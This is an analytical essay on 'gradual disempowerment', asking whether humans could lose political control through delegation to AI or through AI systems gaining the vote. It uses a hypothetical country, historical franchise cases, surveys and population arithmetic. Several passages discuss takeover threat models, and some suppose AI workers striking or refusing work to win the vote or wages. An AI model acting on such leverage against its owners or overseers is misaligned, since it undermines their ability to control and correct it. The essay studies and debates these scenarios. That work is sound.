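The argument linking gradual disempowerment to AI voters starts with companies that sell AI systems. People are likely to keep using a system they have grown fond of, so companies could profit from systems with a name, a memory and a recognisable personality. This is an inference from the general claim that firms compete to use and sell AI. It could be wrong if firms preferred to train their systems not to claim feelings.

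Attachment to such agents might then change what people think AI systems deserve. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* allows that people might come to empathise with AI systems by working with them, but sees no direct competitive reason to let AI own property, since a person can compete by having her AI system make money for her. Later, in trying to make the best case for the theory, the essay suggests an indirect reason, which is that people like ideologies that make sense of what they already do. A manager who lets AI systems make most of her decisions, and doesn't mind if they pursue some aims of their own, may find AI rights attractive because they make her behaviour look principled. The essay considers cultural change on this scale possible but unlikely, partly because such changes often happen when an older generation dies, and it expects people to live much longer by then.

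AI systems might also persuade people that they deserve rights. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compared this with the French court, which read Voltaire even though he was hostile to it, because no supporter of the aristocracy was nearly as witty. He doubted that AI writers would have the same advantage. Even if groups that favoured humans paid for only 1 percent of the AI systems producing content, those systems' work might be about as entertaining as the rest, and human readers would probably prefer its message.

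Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence when institutions stop needing their work. The claim that AI systems gain this influence is a further inference, because their owners might gain it instead. An AI system that could refuse to work might use that bargaining power to demand the vote. The company that owned it would normally resist, because an AI system with citizenship could resign, ask for wages or sue.

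A company would want its systems to have the vote only if it could control how they voted. Suppose one firm in Carrow owned six million enfranchised digital minds and trained them all to support its favourite party. If that party won, the firm's directors would have gained power over everyone else, including the digital minds. This would fit the view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of the theory involve either misaligned AI or a few humans concentrating power. Most people would have lost control of their government to a few other humans rather than to AI.

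In this argument, the law changes after society comes to depend on AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, suggested that if AI systems became the most numerous, productive and charismatic beings in society, they would eventually gain legal personhood. Duvenaud agreed that leaving them without it would be "very unstable", though he admitted that any particular scenario so far ahead sounds far-fetched. He also imagined that a future state might condemn special protection for humans as speciesist and effectively make it illegal to campaign for it. Both men were discussing personhood and power in general, and a right to vote would be a further step.

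On this account, the election ratifies a transfer of control that happened years before. Suppose Carrow goes through both of its futures, one after the other. Its ministries delegate work to software for fifteen years, until no official can write a budget without it. Parliament then gives digital minds the vote, and four years later they elect a government. The new finance minister is a digital citizen, but she uses the same software as her human predecessor, and the budget hardly changes.

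Duvenaud's view of government supports this reading. He says he wouldn't be very scared of a machine government if humans were still indispensable in some important roles, but would be much more scared of a human government if humans weren't. If he is right, whether a state needs people matters more than who wins its elections.

But the word "ratifies" may understate the election's importance. Before the election, Carrow's human ministers could still have rejected the draft, hired foreign experts and trained new officials. Afterwards they would have no legal authority to do so, and losing that authority would matter even though humans had hardly used it for fifteen years. One reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a related point about kings, whose gradual decline into figureheads Kulveit had used as an analogy. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II lost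 his throne. Later English kings gave way politely because they knew what could happen to them.

### Does the label explain anything?

If every loss of human influence counts as gradual disempowerment, then an election lost to AI voters counts, but so does almost anything else that could go wrong. Readers could not tell from the label what caused the loss or how to prevent it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* comes close to this objection. It denies that gradual disempowerment is "an important sui generis risk" (a distinct kind of risk) and treats it as a useful way to think about misaligned AI and concentrated power. Its guess is that either of those dangers is about ten times more likely than all humans losing power after developers have solved technical alignment. The essay describes itself as rough notes after a couple of days' work, so the figure is weak evidence of anything beyond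 its author's scepticism.

Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well, he thinks humans could still lose control gradually. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that the danger would require misalignment. The critic found this helpful but, even under the weaker definition, would still worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

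*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment. AI must first take over consequential decisions, then people must lose meaningful influence, and finally they must lose any realistic way of regaining it. A country has not reached that last stage if its people still have effective decision rights, can replace the AI systems, and have institutions that could change the arrangement. Under this definition, a voter who consults a chatbot is not permanently disempowered, and neither is a ministry that could rehire its economists.

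Whether an election lost to AI voters counts as gradual disempowerment depends on whether humans could recover from it. A human-backed party could win next time if digital citizens were as divided as humans, but the loss could be permanent if their numbers kept growing and humans had no realistic chance of persuading them. In the version of Carrow that went through both futures, the election might remove the last realistic means of recovery, because human ministers would lose the right to reject the software's advice. The election would then be one of the most important events in Carrow's gradual disempowerment.

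Gradual disempowerment, as defined here, also works by replacing human participation. A new voter doesn't replace an existing voter the way a machine replaces the clerk whose job it does. A lost election is therefore an instance of gradual disempowerment only if replacement led to it, for example if parliament gave AI the vote after the country had come to depend on AI workers.

That version of the theory explains something because it excludes some cases. It wouldn't cover an election decided by uploaded citizens who supported themselves, or by voters manufactured with money from a party's donors. Humans could lose either election while employers still needed their labor.

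### Would honest advisers prevent it?

If AI systems gave honest and competent advice, people could ask whether they were losing control and what to do about it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this objection most strongly about the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the dominant states, which it takes to be the United States and China. Each of them would want truthful advice and could presumably get it. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement would expect to suffer for it later. The essay argues that it is hard to see how all of them could gradually lose power, though it accepts that everyone else might lose influence to them.

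Duvenaud calls aligned advisers the biggest reason for hope, but he told 80,000 Hours that they might not be enough, because people can foresee a disaster and still fail to cooperate to prevent it. Before a world war, for example, many people can see the danger, and their efforts to avoid it may even make it worse. Companies also grow more bureaucratic as they age, although everyone in them knows it happens.

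He also doubts that everyone would get the best advice. No government would want its citizens to have AI systems that could organise a really effective protest or coup against it. Officials might keep systems that did whatever they asked, while the public got "hobbled civilian versions".

Kulveit replies that he expects the AI systems advising a government to serve it as an institution, which could leave its human leaders to rubber-stamp whatever the systems decided. Systems that served a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and he thinks both the state and its citizens would fight that. The critic asked why the leaders wouldn't notice the problem and change the systems' goals, and why systems loyal to the state wouldn't protect its people. Both questions are fair, and the answer probably depends on how well the leaders still understood the systems and whether anyone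 else in the government had an interest in stopping them.

The critic also tried to answer the objection. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, so companies might stop selling systems that tell unwelcome truths, and eventually stop using them internally. Two countries that wanted to make an agreement might each need to inspect the other's AI systems but refuse to reveal their own training data and code. The critic found this case more convincing than expected, but still doesn't rate the threat highly, because AI systems would have to be truthful wherever people could check them, and that honesty might extend to other subjects.

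The objection is harder to answer for elections than for delegation in general. A country that wants to slow automation needs its firms to hold back together and may need rival states to do the same, but one parliament can reject a law giving digital minds the vote. An adviser could use simple arithmetic to warn that parliament that digital voters would soon outnumber humans. Competition between countries could still make the law harder to reject if productive digital minds moved to wherever they could vote.

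Honest advice wouldn't settle what people value, though. A member of Carrow's parliament could accept the forecast and still vote for the law because she thought it wrong to exclude digital minds. An honest adviser would help her write a speech supporting it. If the adviser were itself a digital mind, it would have a personal interest in the law, and her opponents might distrust its advice even if the advice was accurate.

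Humans who were well advised and still in control would probably lose an election to AI voters only after knowingly taking that risk, most likely for moral reasons. That would be a separate route to losing control from gradual disempowerment. If they wanted to refuse AIs the vote and couldn't, they had probably already lost much of their control, as the theory of gradual disempowerment implies.

### What would count against the theory

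No AI has voted in a public election, so evidence on this point would have to come from future events. The clearest counterexample would be a country where humans still did most of the work and paid most of the taxes, but lost control of the government after giving digital minds the vote for moral reasons. The theory would be wrong about that election, and several such cases would suggest that dependence on AI isn't the usual cause of humans losing control.

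Comparing countries would also help test the theory. If dependence on AI leads countries to give AIs the vote, then among countries where people hold similar moral views, those more dependent on AI should pass laws enfranchising AIs more often. If they didn't, the theory would be wrong about the cause.

A new government's actions would also help show when humans lost power. If the election merely ratified an earlier transfer, budgets and laws should change little afterward. But if Carrow's digital majority took office and immediately cut human pensions, which the old government had protected for years, then human voters would have had real influence until the election took it away.

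If people kept real control for decades after their work had stopped mattering, that would be strong evidence against the theory, because explicit control would have survived without much implicit alignment to support it. For example, people might vote out a government, order its successor to remove AI from the ministries, and see the order carried out at great expense.

Defenders of the theory could explain away many of these results, because any country that gave AI the vote would presumably already depend on AI for something. To prevent that, they would have to say in advance how much dependence counts. They might, for instance, require that the government be unable to keep collecting taxes if its AI systems were switched off for a month.

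## Would AI gain the vote before or after humans lost their bargaining power?

A similar test works for people. Suppose every human worker in Carrow stayed home for a month. If the power failed and the hospitals closed, Carrow would still need human work, and its people would have *bargaining power*, meaning they could win concessions by threatening to withhold something. If almost nothing happened, they would have lost most of that power.

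The two views differ mainly on when humans lose their bargaining power. If humans lose it first and AI systems gain the vote later, an election lost to AI voters mostly confirms a loss of power that has already happened. If AI systems gain the vote while the country still needs people, the election could take power from humans who still have plenty of it.

### Four possible countries

| | Institutions still need human work | Institutions can do without human work |
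|---|---|---|
| **AI systems cannot vote** | Humans have both the vote and bargaining power, as they do today | Only humans vote, but a general strike would change little |
| **AI systems can vote** | Digital voters can win elections, but humans can still strike | Digital voters can win elections, and humans have nothing to withhold |

Every country today has human voters and depends on human workers. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has stayed around 60 percent of US economic output for over a century, and that consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. Because people do most of the work and buying, governments and firms can't easily ignore them.

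Suppose that Carrow never gives AI systems the vote, but machines come to do nearly all the work. The treasury taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, and the parties compete over how large that income should be. Humans win every election because nobody else can stand or vote. But if a government stopped holding elections, citizens would have little leverage over it beyond their anger.

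Carrow could also give digital minds the vote while it still needed human labour. Suppose most of its digital citizens are uploads and their copies, who do the accounting, legal work and programming. Robots are still clumsy, so humans wire the data centres, nurse the sick and serve in the army. A party backed by digital voters wins the election and announces a cut to human pensions. The electricians stop replacing failed parts in the data centres, and within a month the government withdraws the cut. Humans have lost control of parliament but can still block some of what it does.

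This country is possible if software improves faster than robots do. It is also the clearest case of one route happening without the other, because AI systems have won an election without first replacing the people they defeated in their jobs. The situation might not last long, though, because a government that had just lost to its electricians would have a strong reason to pay for robots that could do their work. Before the 1984 miners' strike, the British government reduced its dependence on the miners by stockpiling coal at power stations, and it outlasted the strike.

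If AI systems vote in Carrow and nobody there needs human work, either change could have come first. Machines might have replaced workers before parliament passed the franchise law, in which case the theory of gradual disempowerment explains most of what happened. Or digital voters might have won power first and then paid for the machines that replaced workers. An observer who saw only the final result couldn't tell which had happened.

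Being needed doesn't automatically give workers bargaining power. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers, who risked their lives if they refused to work. Similarly, a company might depend completely on AI workers, but they might still have no bargaining power if it could delete any that refused to work and start a fresh copy.

### How each route could lead to the other

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that giving AIs some rights could make both gradual and sudden takeovers easier. This suggests a compromise between the two views, in which AI voting and delegation to AI are different causes of humans losing control, but each can make the other more likely.

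The pensions dispute shows how AI votes could lead to delegation. A digital majority could also repeal a law that requires a human to approve each benefit decision, or let AI systems serve as judges. It might do this without hostility to humans, just because its members found human officials slow. Delegation could also lead to AI systems gaining the vote, for example if people grew attached to their AI colleagues or AI workers went on strike, as the previous section described.

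Each route could also slow the other. A digital worker who can quit, demand wages and sue costs more than one who can't, so firms in a country that gave AI systems these rights would have less reason to replace people with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that freedoms could reduce an AI system's incentive to deceive people or seize power, because it could pursue its goals openly. If so, granting some rights early might make both routes less dangerous. The right to own property or to leave an employer would do this more safely than the vote, since one vote for each running copy would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

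MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a country with legal protections for digital beings could fall behind one without them. Competition between countries would then encourage governments to delegate work to AI systems but discourage them from giving those systems rights. This is a reason to expect delegation to come before AI voting rights, at least among rivals that watch each other closely.

Delegation may also reduce the demand for AI votes, because an AI system that already writes the budget gains little from a ballot. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes an early step towards AI proxies, an experiment that trained six existing language models on preferences Brazilians had expressed during the 2022 presidential election to study how well the models could predict people's political choices. If such proxies filled in people's ballots, a country would fall between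 the two rows of the table, because AI systems would be choosing how to vote without having the legal right to vote themselves.

So far, voters haven't shown much enthusiasm for AI politicians. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" candidacy won only 516 votes in 2022, fewer than in the previous election. This is poor evidence about what voters would do now, because Tama is one small city and the AI systems of 2022 were much weaker than today's.

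The mixed view is probably closer to the truth than either view alone, but it is easier to defend because it allows for almost any order of events. It would be more useful with a claim about which influence is stronger. The history of voting rights offers some evidence about this, since many groups have gained the vote and historians know roughly what those groups could threaten to do.

### Votes as a promise

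During the nineteenth century, most Western societies extended the right to vote, and large programmes of redistribution followed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that political elites gave more people the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. In their account, elites could have handed out money instead and kept their power, but poorer citizens couldn't have relied on the payments continuing once the danger had passed. Giving those citizens the vote changed who would decide future taxes, so it worked as a promise that the elite couldn't easily break.

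Suppose, using invented numbers, that the poor can organise a serious revolt in only one year out of ten. The elite offers them a payment worth 10 in that year, and everyone knows the elite will pay nothing in the other nine. A successful revolt would be worth 4 a year to the poor after the damage, or 40 over the ten years, so they refuse the payment and revolt. If they had the vote, they could pass taxes worth 5 a year to them, or 50 in total. They would prefer that to a revolt, and the elite may prefer it to losing everything.

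If the poor could revolt in any year, the elite would have to keep paying them at least 4 a year to prevent it, so the poor would need the vote less. The vote is therefore most useful to people who are powerful now and expect to be weaker later.

Digital minds could be in this position. Shulman and Bostrom expect owners to replace older AI minds with newer editions, so a generation of digital workers might be able to stop the economy one year and be obsolete the next. They would have good reason to demand the vote instead of accepting a temporary concession such as a pay rise. But they would need to be able to strike, which their owners would try to prevent.

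If AI systems gained the vote this way, the economy would already depend on them. That supports only part of the case for treating elections as an instance of gradual disempowerment, because an economy can depend on AI systems and people at the same time, as a hospital depends on both surgeons and nurses. Digital workers could win the vote by striking in a country where a strike by human electricians could also halt the economy.

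The argument also gives human voters some reason for hope. People who won the vote when they posed a threat often kept it, and used it, after the threat had passed. Humans might likewise keep real influence for some time after their work stopped mattering, because they would already have the vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect this protection to weaken, since a state that needed little from its citizens would lose less by taking away their liberties. The vote holds the elite to its promise only while cancelling elections would be worse for the elite than losing them.

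Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is one of several explanations of the nineteenth-century reforms, and they circulated a correction to their paper in 2018. The elites in their theory also knew the size of the excluded population. If a parliament gave the vote to 50,000 striking digital workers, it might find millions of them on the register a few years later. That risk could lead it to choose repression or a permanent pay rise instead.

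Kulveit and colleagues rely more on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive to their subjects because rulers needed money and soldiers for their wars and had to bargain with the people who could supply them. Kulveit and colleagues extend this to schools and voting rights, and suggest that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. They add that even ordinary tax collection depends on most people paying voluntarily.

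In Tilly's argument, people can gain political influence without threatening revolution, because a farmer who hides his grain or a conscript who deserts can weaken a government without wanting to overthrow it. If people gain influence because the government needs what they provide, AI systems that did the work and paid the taxes might gain some too. But a state that owned its AI systems wouldn't have to bargain with them. Tilly's history therefore helps explain why humans might lose influence more than why AI systems would gain the vote.

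The experience of the Gulf states counts against the idea that depending on workers leads to giving them the vote. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, close to nine in ten residents are foreigners. They have done most of the work for decades but can't vote in national elections. Employers can send home a worker who causes trouble and recruit another, and the owner of a digital workforce could do roughly the same with copies of an AI.

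### What happened in oil states

Oil-rich countries are the closest existing parallel to a state that doesn't need its citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets most of its income from abroad, such as from oil sales, and so depends less on taxing its own people. Kulveit and colleagues think that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. A state funded mainly by taxes on a few AI companies might treat its citizens the same way.

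Researchers disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross reported that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other factors. He found some support for several explanations, including low taxes, generous public spending and well-funded security forces.

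Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing different countries could mislead, because a country might have both oil and a dictator for reasons that long predate its oil industry. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. They found little sign that it did, and some results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil became harmful to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and began to keep much more of the money.

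That reply suggests that the effect depends on who receives the income. If AI profits went to millions of human shareholders, the government would still have to tax people who could complain and vote. If the profits went straight to the treasury, or to two or three companies close to the government, the comparison with an oil state would be stronger.

The order of events also seems to matter. Norway was a well-established democracy when companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969, and it remains one. Today's democracies would also have elections, courts and free newspapers before any large AI revenues arrived. This is modest evidence that human votes could survive the loss of some bargaining power. The evidence is only modest because Norway's government still needed Norwegians to run its schools, police its streets and collect its taxes, and no oil state has ever been able to do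 without people altogether.

### Votes for people with little leverage

Digital minds may not have to become economically powerful before they can vote. Some groups have gained the vote even though they couldn't have organised a revolt or brought the economy to a stop. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 2002 that the government couldn't deny the vote to prisoners serving long sentences. Spain changed its electoral law in 2018 and restored the vote to about 100,000 people with intellectual disabilities or mental illness. In both countries the argument was mainly about equal citizenship.

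New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after years of petitions. Women did much of the country's work, but nobody seriously expected them to overthrow the government. Persuasion and party politics seem to explain the reform better than fear of revolt does.

These cases support the view that digital minds could gain the vote for moral reasons while humans still had plenty of bargaining power. But the new voters were already members of the community, often relatives of the people who decided, and the legislators knew roughly how many there would be. Digital minds may differ in both respects. Spain's 100,000 new voters were a fraction of one percent of its electorate, and their number couldn't grow through copying, as the number of digital minds might.

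Uploading is the most plausible way for AI systems to gain the vote before humans lose their bargaining power. A man whose mother had uploaded herself might want her to keep her vote for the same reasons that a Spanish family wanted a disabled son to have one. Parliament might also see little risk in agreeing if only a few thousand people had uploaded. The copying would come after uploads had secured the vote.

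### Where companies already vote

Companies already have a role in local elections in a few places, even though they are neither human nor conscious. The City of London, the British capital's central financial district, has fewer than ten thousand residents and several hundred thousand workers. Businesses there can appoint people to vote in local council elections. A firm with up to nine workers appoints one voter. Firms with 10 to 50 workers appoint one for every five, and larger firms appoint ten plus one for every 50 workers beyond the first 50.

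Under this formula a firm with 550 workers has 20 votes, but it would have only one if it replaced all but nine of them with AI systems. The City's rule ties a company's political influence to the number of humans it employs, so automation would reduce that influence unless someone changed the definition of a worker. Defenders of business voting could then argue that a firm with a thousand AI accountants matters as much to the district as one with a thousand human accountants.

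Newark, Delaware, had a looser rule. In a 2018 referendum, a man who managed property through many separate companies reportedly cast 31 votes, one for each company. The city later changed its rules. Forming a company takes some paperwork and a small fee, so the vote was a small, real example of the problem with copying digital minds.

The comparison is limited because a human decided how each of those 31 companies voted, so AI systems gained nothing from it. The votes were also local, and the residents who could change the rule still greatly outnumbered the companies that benefited from it. Still, the two places show that governments sometimes give votes to artificial entities without thinking that they have feelings and without any threat of revolt. It was enough that businesses pay local taxes and property owners have money at stake.

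Examples like these might also affect public opinion. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 people online about 11 possible rights for future AI systems and robots. The list included a nationality, pay and freedom of speech, but not the vote. Participants supported only protection from cruel treatment. After reading a short message meant to correct misconceptions, they became less opposed to the other ten rights. The most effective message gave examples of non-human entities that already have legal rights. Most of the participants' views still fell short of support, and an experiment lasting a few minutes can't show whether a change of mind will last until an election.

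### What experts and the public expect

The best available forecast comes from *Futures with Digital Minds*, for which Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, which is narrower than the definition used here. For the questions on public attitudes, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI system created by 2040 and describe the world ten years later.

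Fifty participants estimated what percentage of citizens would then support civil rights for digital minds, such as self-ownership, in addition to protection from harm. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean was 32.3 percent. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23.1 percentage points, and the middle half spanned 25 points. Only one in ten expected a majority of citizens to support these rights. The median for basic protection from harm was 50 percent.

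The question didn't mention voting, and someone could support self-ownership for digital minds but not the vote. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably included too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Both points suggest that support for AI voting rights could be lower than 30 percent, though specialists' guesses about what other people will think decades from now could be wrong in either direction.

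Some participants thought that people would be more generous once they were richer, which would put civil rights after a long period of automation. Others expected people to oppose rights that threatened their own power or their income from unpaid AI systems. One participant suggested that protection from harm would come first and civil rights later, as has often happened for humans. Another possibility was that most humans would become digital minds, and the distinction between humans and AIs would stop mattering.

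Surveys of the public give similar numbers when they ask people to assume that an AI system has feelings. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked some of them to imagine an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience, and whether it should have civil and political rights such as citizenship and voting:

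| | Agree | Disagree | Number asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 36% | 48% | 340 |
| AI researchers | 29% | 49% | 231 |

More than a third of the public agreed, which is surprisingly high for a question that mentioned voting. In The Center Square's poll, only 11 percent supported eventual legal rights or personhood for advanced systems. The questions and samples differed, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that Dreksler and colleagues told people to assume the AI system had experiences. If so, support for AI voting rights may depend heavily on whether people come to believe that AI systems have experiences. Their question also combined voting with free expression, so some who agreed may have been thinking mainly about speech.

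Belief that AI is sentient is already fairly common. Manoli et al. (2024) reported that one in five American adults in 2023 thought some AI systems were sentient, and that 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the next round of the same survey, from late 2024. Of 1,099 adults, 17 percent thought sentient AI already existed and 38 percent weren't sure. But 66 percent supported a ban on developing it, up from 58 percent in 2021. An effective ban would keep humans from losing elections to AI voters, because there would be no sentient AI to give the vote to, but ministries could still delegate to systems without feelings.

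Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) covers 353 people who had used an AI tool for emotional support. In September 2025, 38 percent of them favoured limited rights for very advanced AI, 34 percent favoured none, and only 8 percent wanted rights similar to those of humans. The sample is small, with a margin of error of nearly seven points, and using a chatbot for support is different from loving one. Still, the results give little reason to think that attachment to AI systems will quickly turn into support for giving them the vote.

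Public disapproval is a bigger obstacle to AI votes than to delegation. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 American citizens, found that 73 percent opposed letting AI tools recommend how people should vote and 8 percent supported it. Yet people can ask a chatbot for such advice without anyone's permission, while a digital mind can't register to vote until a legislature or a court lets it. Delegation can therefore spread even while most people dislike it, which again suggests that it will come first.

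Experts' views of the technology also suggest that humans would lose bargaining power first. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, 89 percent of experts thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. Caviola and Saad caution that participants may have been confident that AGI was close and less sure about digital minds. AGI would also take time to replace people, especially in manual jobs. But if the experts are right, software will be able to do most office work before there are any digital minds to give the vote to.

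Digital minds might then become numerous long before they could vote. The median participant thought that within five years of the first one, digital minds together could have as much capacity for wellbeing as a billion humans. A few digital minds might have very large capacities, so this isn't a count of individuals. Suppose, though, that Carrow already had twenty million of them when parliament first debated the franchise. Members would be choosing whether to make humans a minority of voters at the next election, rather than whether to add a harmless half a percent to the electorate, as in the earlier story. Most would probably refuse unless the digital minds could force them to agree. If AI systems are to gain the vote while humans still have bargaining power, they will probably have to gain it while there are still few of them.

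## How fast each route moves and what would show it

If a parliament gave the vote to a few digital minds, it could use simple arithmetic and an assumed doubling time for their population to work out how long they would stay few. The pace of delegation is harder to estimate, even with far more data.

### Elections on a doubling schedule

An invented country ten times the size of Carrow has 100 million human voters. Its parliament gives the vote to 1 million digital minds, about 1 percent of the new electorate, and their number doubles every six months. The country holds elections in years 3 and 7. For simplicity, everyone votes and the number of human voters stays the same.

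Call the number of human voters H, the starting number of digital voters D, and the doubling time in years T. After t years, digital voters cast this share of the ballots:

share = (D × 2^(t/T)) / (H + D × 2^(t/T))

Digital voters become a majority when they outnumber human voters. If there are D digital voters at the start, their number doubles every T years, and the number of human voters stays at H, this takes T × log₂(H/D) years. Starting from 100 human voters for every digital voter, it takes about 6.6 doublings.

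| Doubling time | Election in year 3 | Election in year 7 | Digital voters pass half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 64 million digital voters, 39% of votes | 16.4 billion, over 99% | After 3.3 years |
| Twelve months | 8 million, 7% | 128 million, 56% | After 6.6 years |

In the faster version, digital voters become a majority about four months after the year-3 election. The government in office at that point is the last one that humans could have elected without digital support.

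Digital voters' share of this electorate looks harmless until shortly before it reaches half. It is 6 percent two years before that point and 20 percent one year before. Starting with 99 percent fewer digital voters would only double the wait. If parliament enfranchised 10,000 digital minds instead of 1 million, they would need 13.3 doublings to catch up with humans.

Digital voters could change results much sooner than this. A *pivotal bloc* is a group of voters, smaller than a majority, that can change the result by voting together. If humans split 51 to 49, the winning party leads by 2 million votes, and just over 2 million digital voters could reverse the result by all backing the other party. The digital electorate would reach that size a little over six months after the law took effect, or a little over a year in the slower version. In the slower version's year-3 election, the 8 million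 digital voters would cast only 7 percent of the votes, but they could reverse a result that close by splitting slightly more than 5 to 3 in favour of the party that most humans had voted against.

Deciding a close election would give AI voters much less power than controlling a government. The winning party would still get 49 million of its votes from humans and would have to keep them happy. In many countries, pensioners and farmers swing elections but don't control the government.

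### What could break the schedule

The year-7 figure in the faster version, 16.4 billion digital voters, is about twice the number of people on Earth. If each one used 100 watts, roughly what a resting human body uses, they would need more than three times as much electricity as the United States consumes. Growth would presumably slow well before that. But a limit on computing power could keep digital voters from becoming a majority and still leave them with plenty of influence. If chips and power limited digital minds to 50 million, they would cast a third of the votes indefinitely and be 25 times as numerous as a pivotal bloc needs to be in a 51 to 49 race.

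A doubling time of six months isn't absurd for a technology in its early years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computing power used in notable AI training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, doubling every five and a half months. The estimate is rough: for 2022 to 2024, the 90 percent interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year, which puts the doubling time anywhere from about twenty months to less than four. These figures measure the computing power used to build one system. The number of digital minds would depend on how many copies someone was willing to run, and the number of voters on how many of those copies the law recognised.

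MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that many political institutions work to fixed schedules, which can fall behind when everything else speeds up. In the pandemic, for example, a key US meeting on approving the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give 15 days' public notice. Elections are a much bigger example, since in the faster version the digital electorate doubles eight times between the two elections, growing 256-fold.

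Registration rules could delay the schedule. If digital minds had to exist for two years before they could vote, only 4 million would qualify in year 3. But the waiting period would postpone the growth without slowing it, so about a billion would qualify by year 7. Capping digital votes or giving them less weight would change the formula.

Low human turnout would also increase the digital share of the vote. About 65 percent of eligible Americans now vote in presidential elections. If the same share of humans voted in year 3 and every digital citizen did, there would be 64 million digital votes and 65 million human ones. Digital voters would then cast just under half of all votes, instead of the 39 percent they would cast if every eligible human voted.

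All of these sums count voters and say nothing about what they want, and a divided digital majority might change very little.

### Delegation has no election day

For the second route, suppose that every decision a ministry makes passes through four stages: drafting, advising the minister on the draft, review, and implementation. At each stage, a person either really decides, meaning she weighs the case herself and could choose differently, or accepts whatever the software produces.

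If people really decide 90 percent of cases at each of the four stages, and the stages are independent, people decide at all four in 66 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 70 percent per stage, that falls to 24 percent. In the table below, the human share of each stage starts at 90 percent and falls by five percentage points a year, which is again an invented rate.

| Year | Human share of each stage | Humans decide at all four stages | Humans decide at one stage or more |
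|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 66% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 80% | 41% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 70% | 24% | 99% |
| 8 | 50% | 6% | 94% |

In year 4 the minister could tell parliament that a human takes part in 99 percent of her ministry's decisions, and a critic could reply that humans control only 24 percent of them from start to finish. Both would be right, but neither figure shows who is in control, because some stages matter more than others. A careful reviewer who rejects bad drafts may keep control even if software writes every one of them, while a reviewer who signs two hundred drafts a day probably doesn't.

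The 24 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that each stage divides cases between people and software independently of the others. Ministries would most likely give software the routine cases at every stage and keep the difficult ones for people. If people handled the same 70 percent of cases at every stage, 70 percent of decisions would be human throughout. In the worst arrangement, software would handle at least one stage of every case, and no decision would be human throughout.

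There is also some evidence that automating one stage puts pressure on the next. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, says that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its own software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, checking that code has become the bottleneck because people can't read it as fast as Claude writes it. A ministry in the same position could hire more reviewers, accept a queue, or let software do some of the reviewing, which is the only option that is both cheap and quick.

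It would be hard to say when this ministry lost control. When people still decide 84 percent of cases at each stage, fewer than half of decisions are made by people from start to finish, but no visible event would mark that point. The percentages also don't measure whether officials could take the work back. A ministry at 50 percent that still trained its own economists might be safer than one at 70 percent that had stopped doing so.

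### How many businesses use AI

The best regular data on the spread of AI come from the US Census Bureau, which asks employers every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 17.3 percent in the period ending 16 November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the period ending 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation by the consultancy Kent Applied. The figure for the two weeks to 1 November was 25.0 percent. At that first year's growth rate, the share would double in a little under two years.

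Firms' plans for using AI have become a reasonable guide to what they do next. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to early May 2026, between 20 and 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. Actual use was close to this but slightly higher. TechInformed reports that economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared earlier forecasts with later results and found that the forecasts had become more accurate by late 2025.

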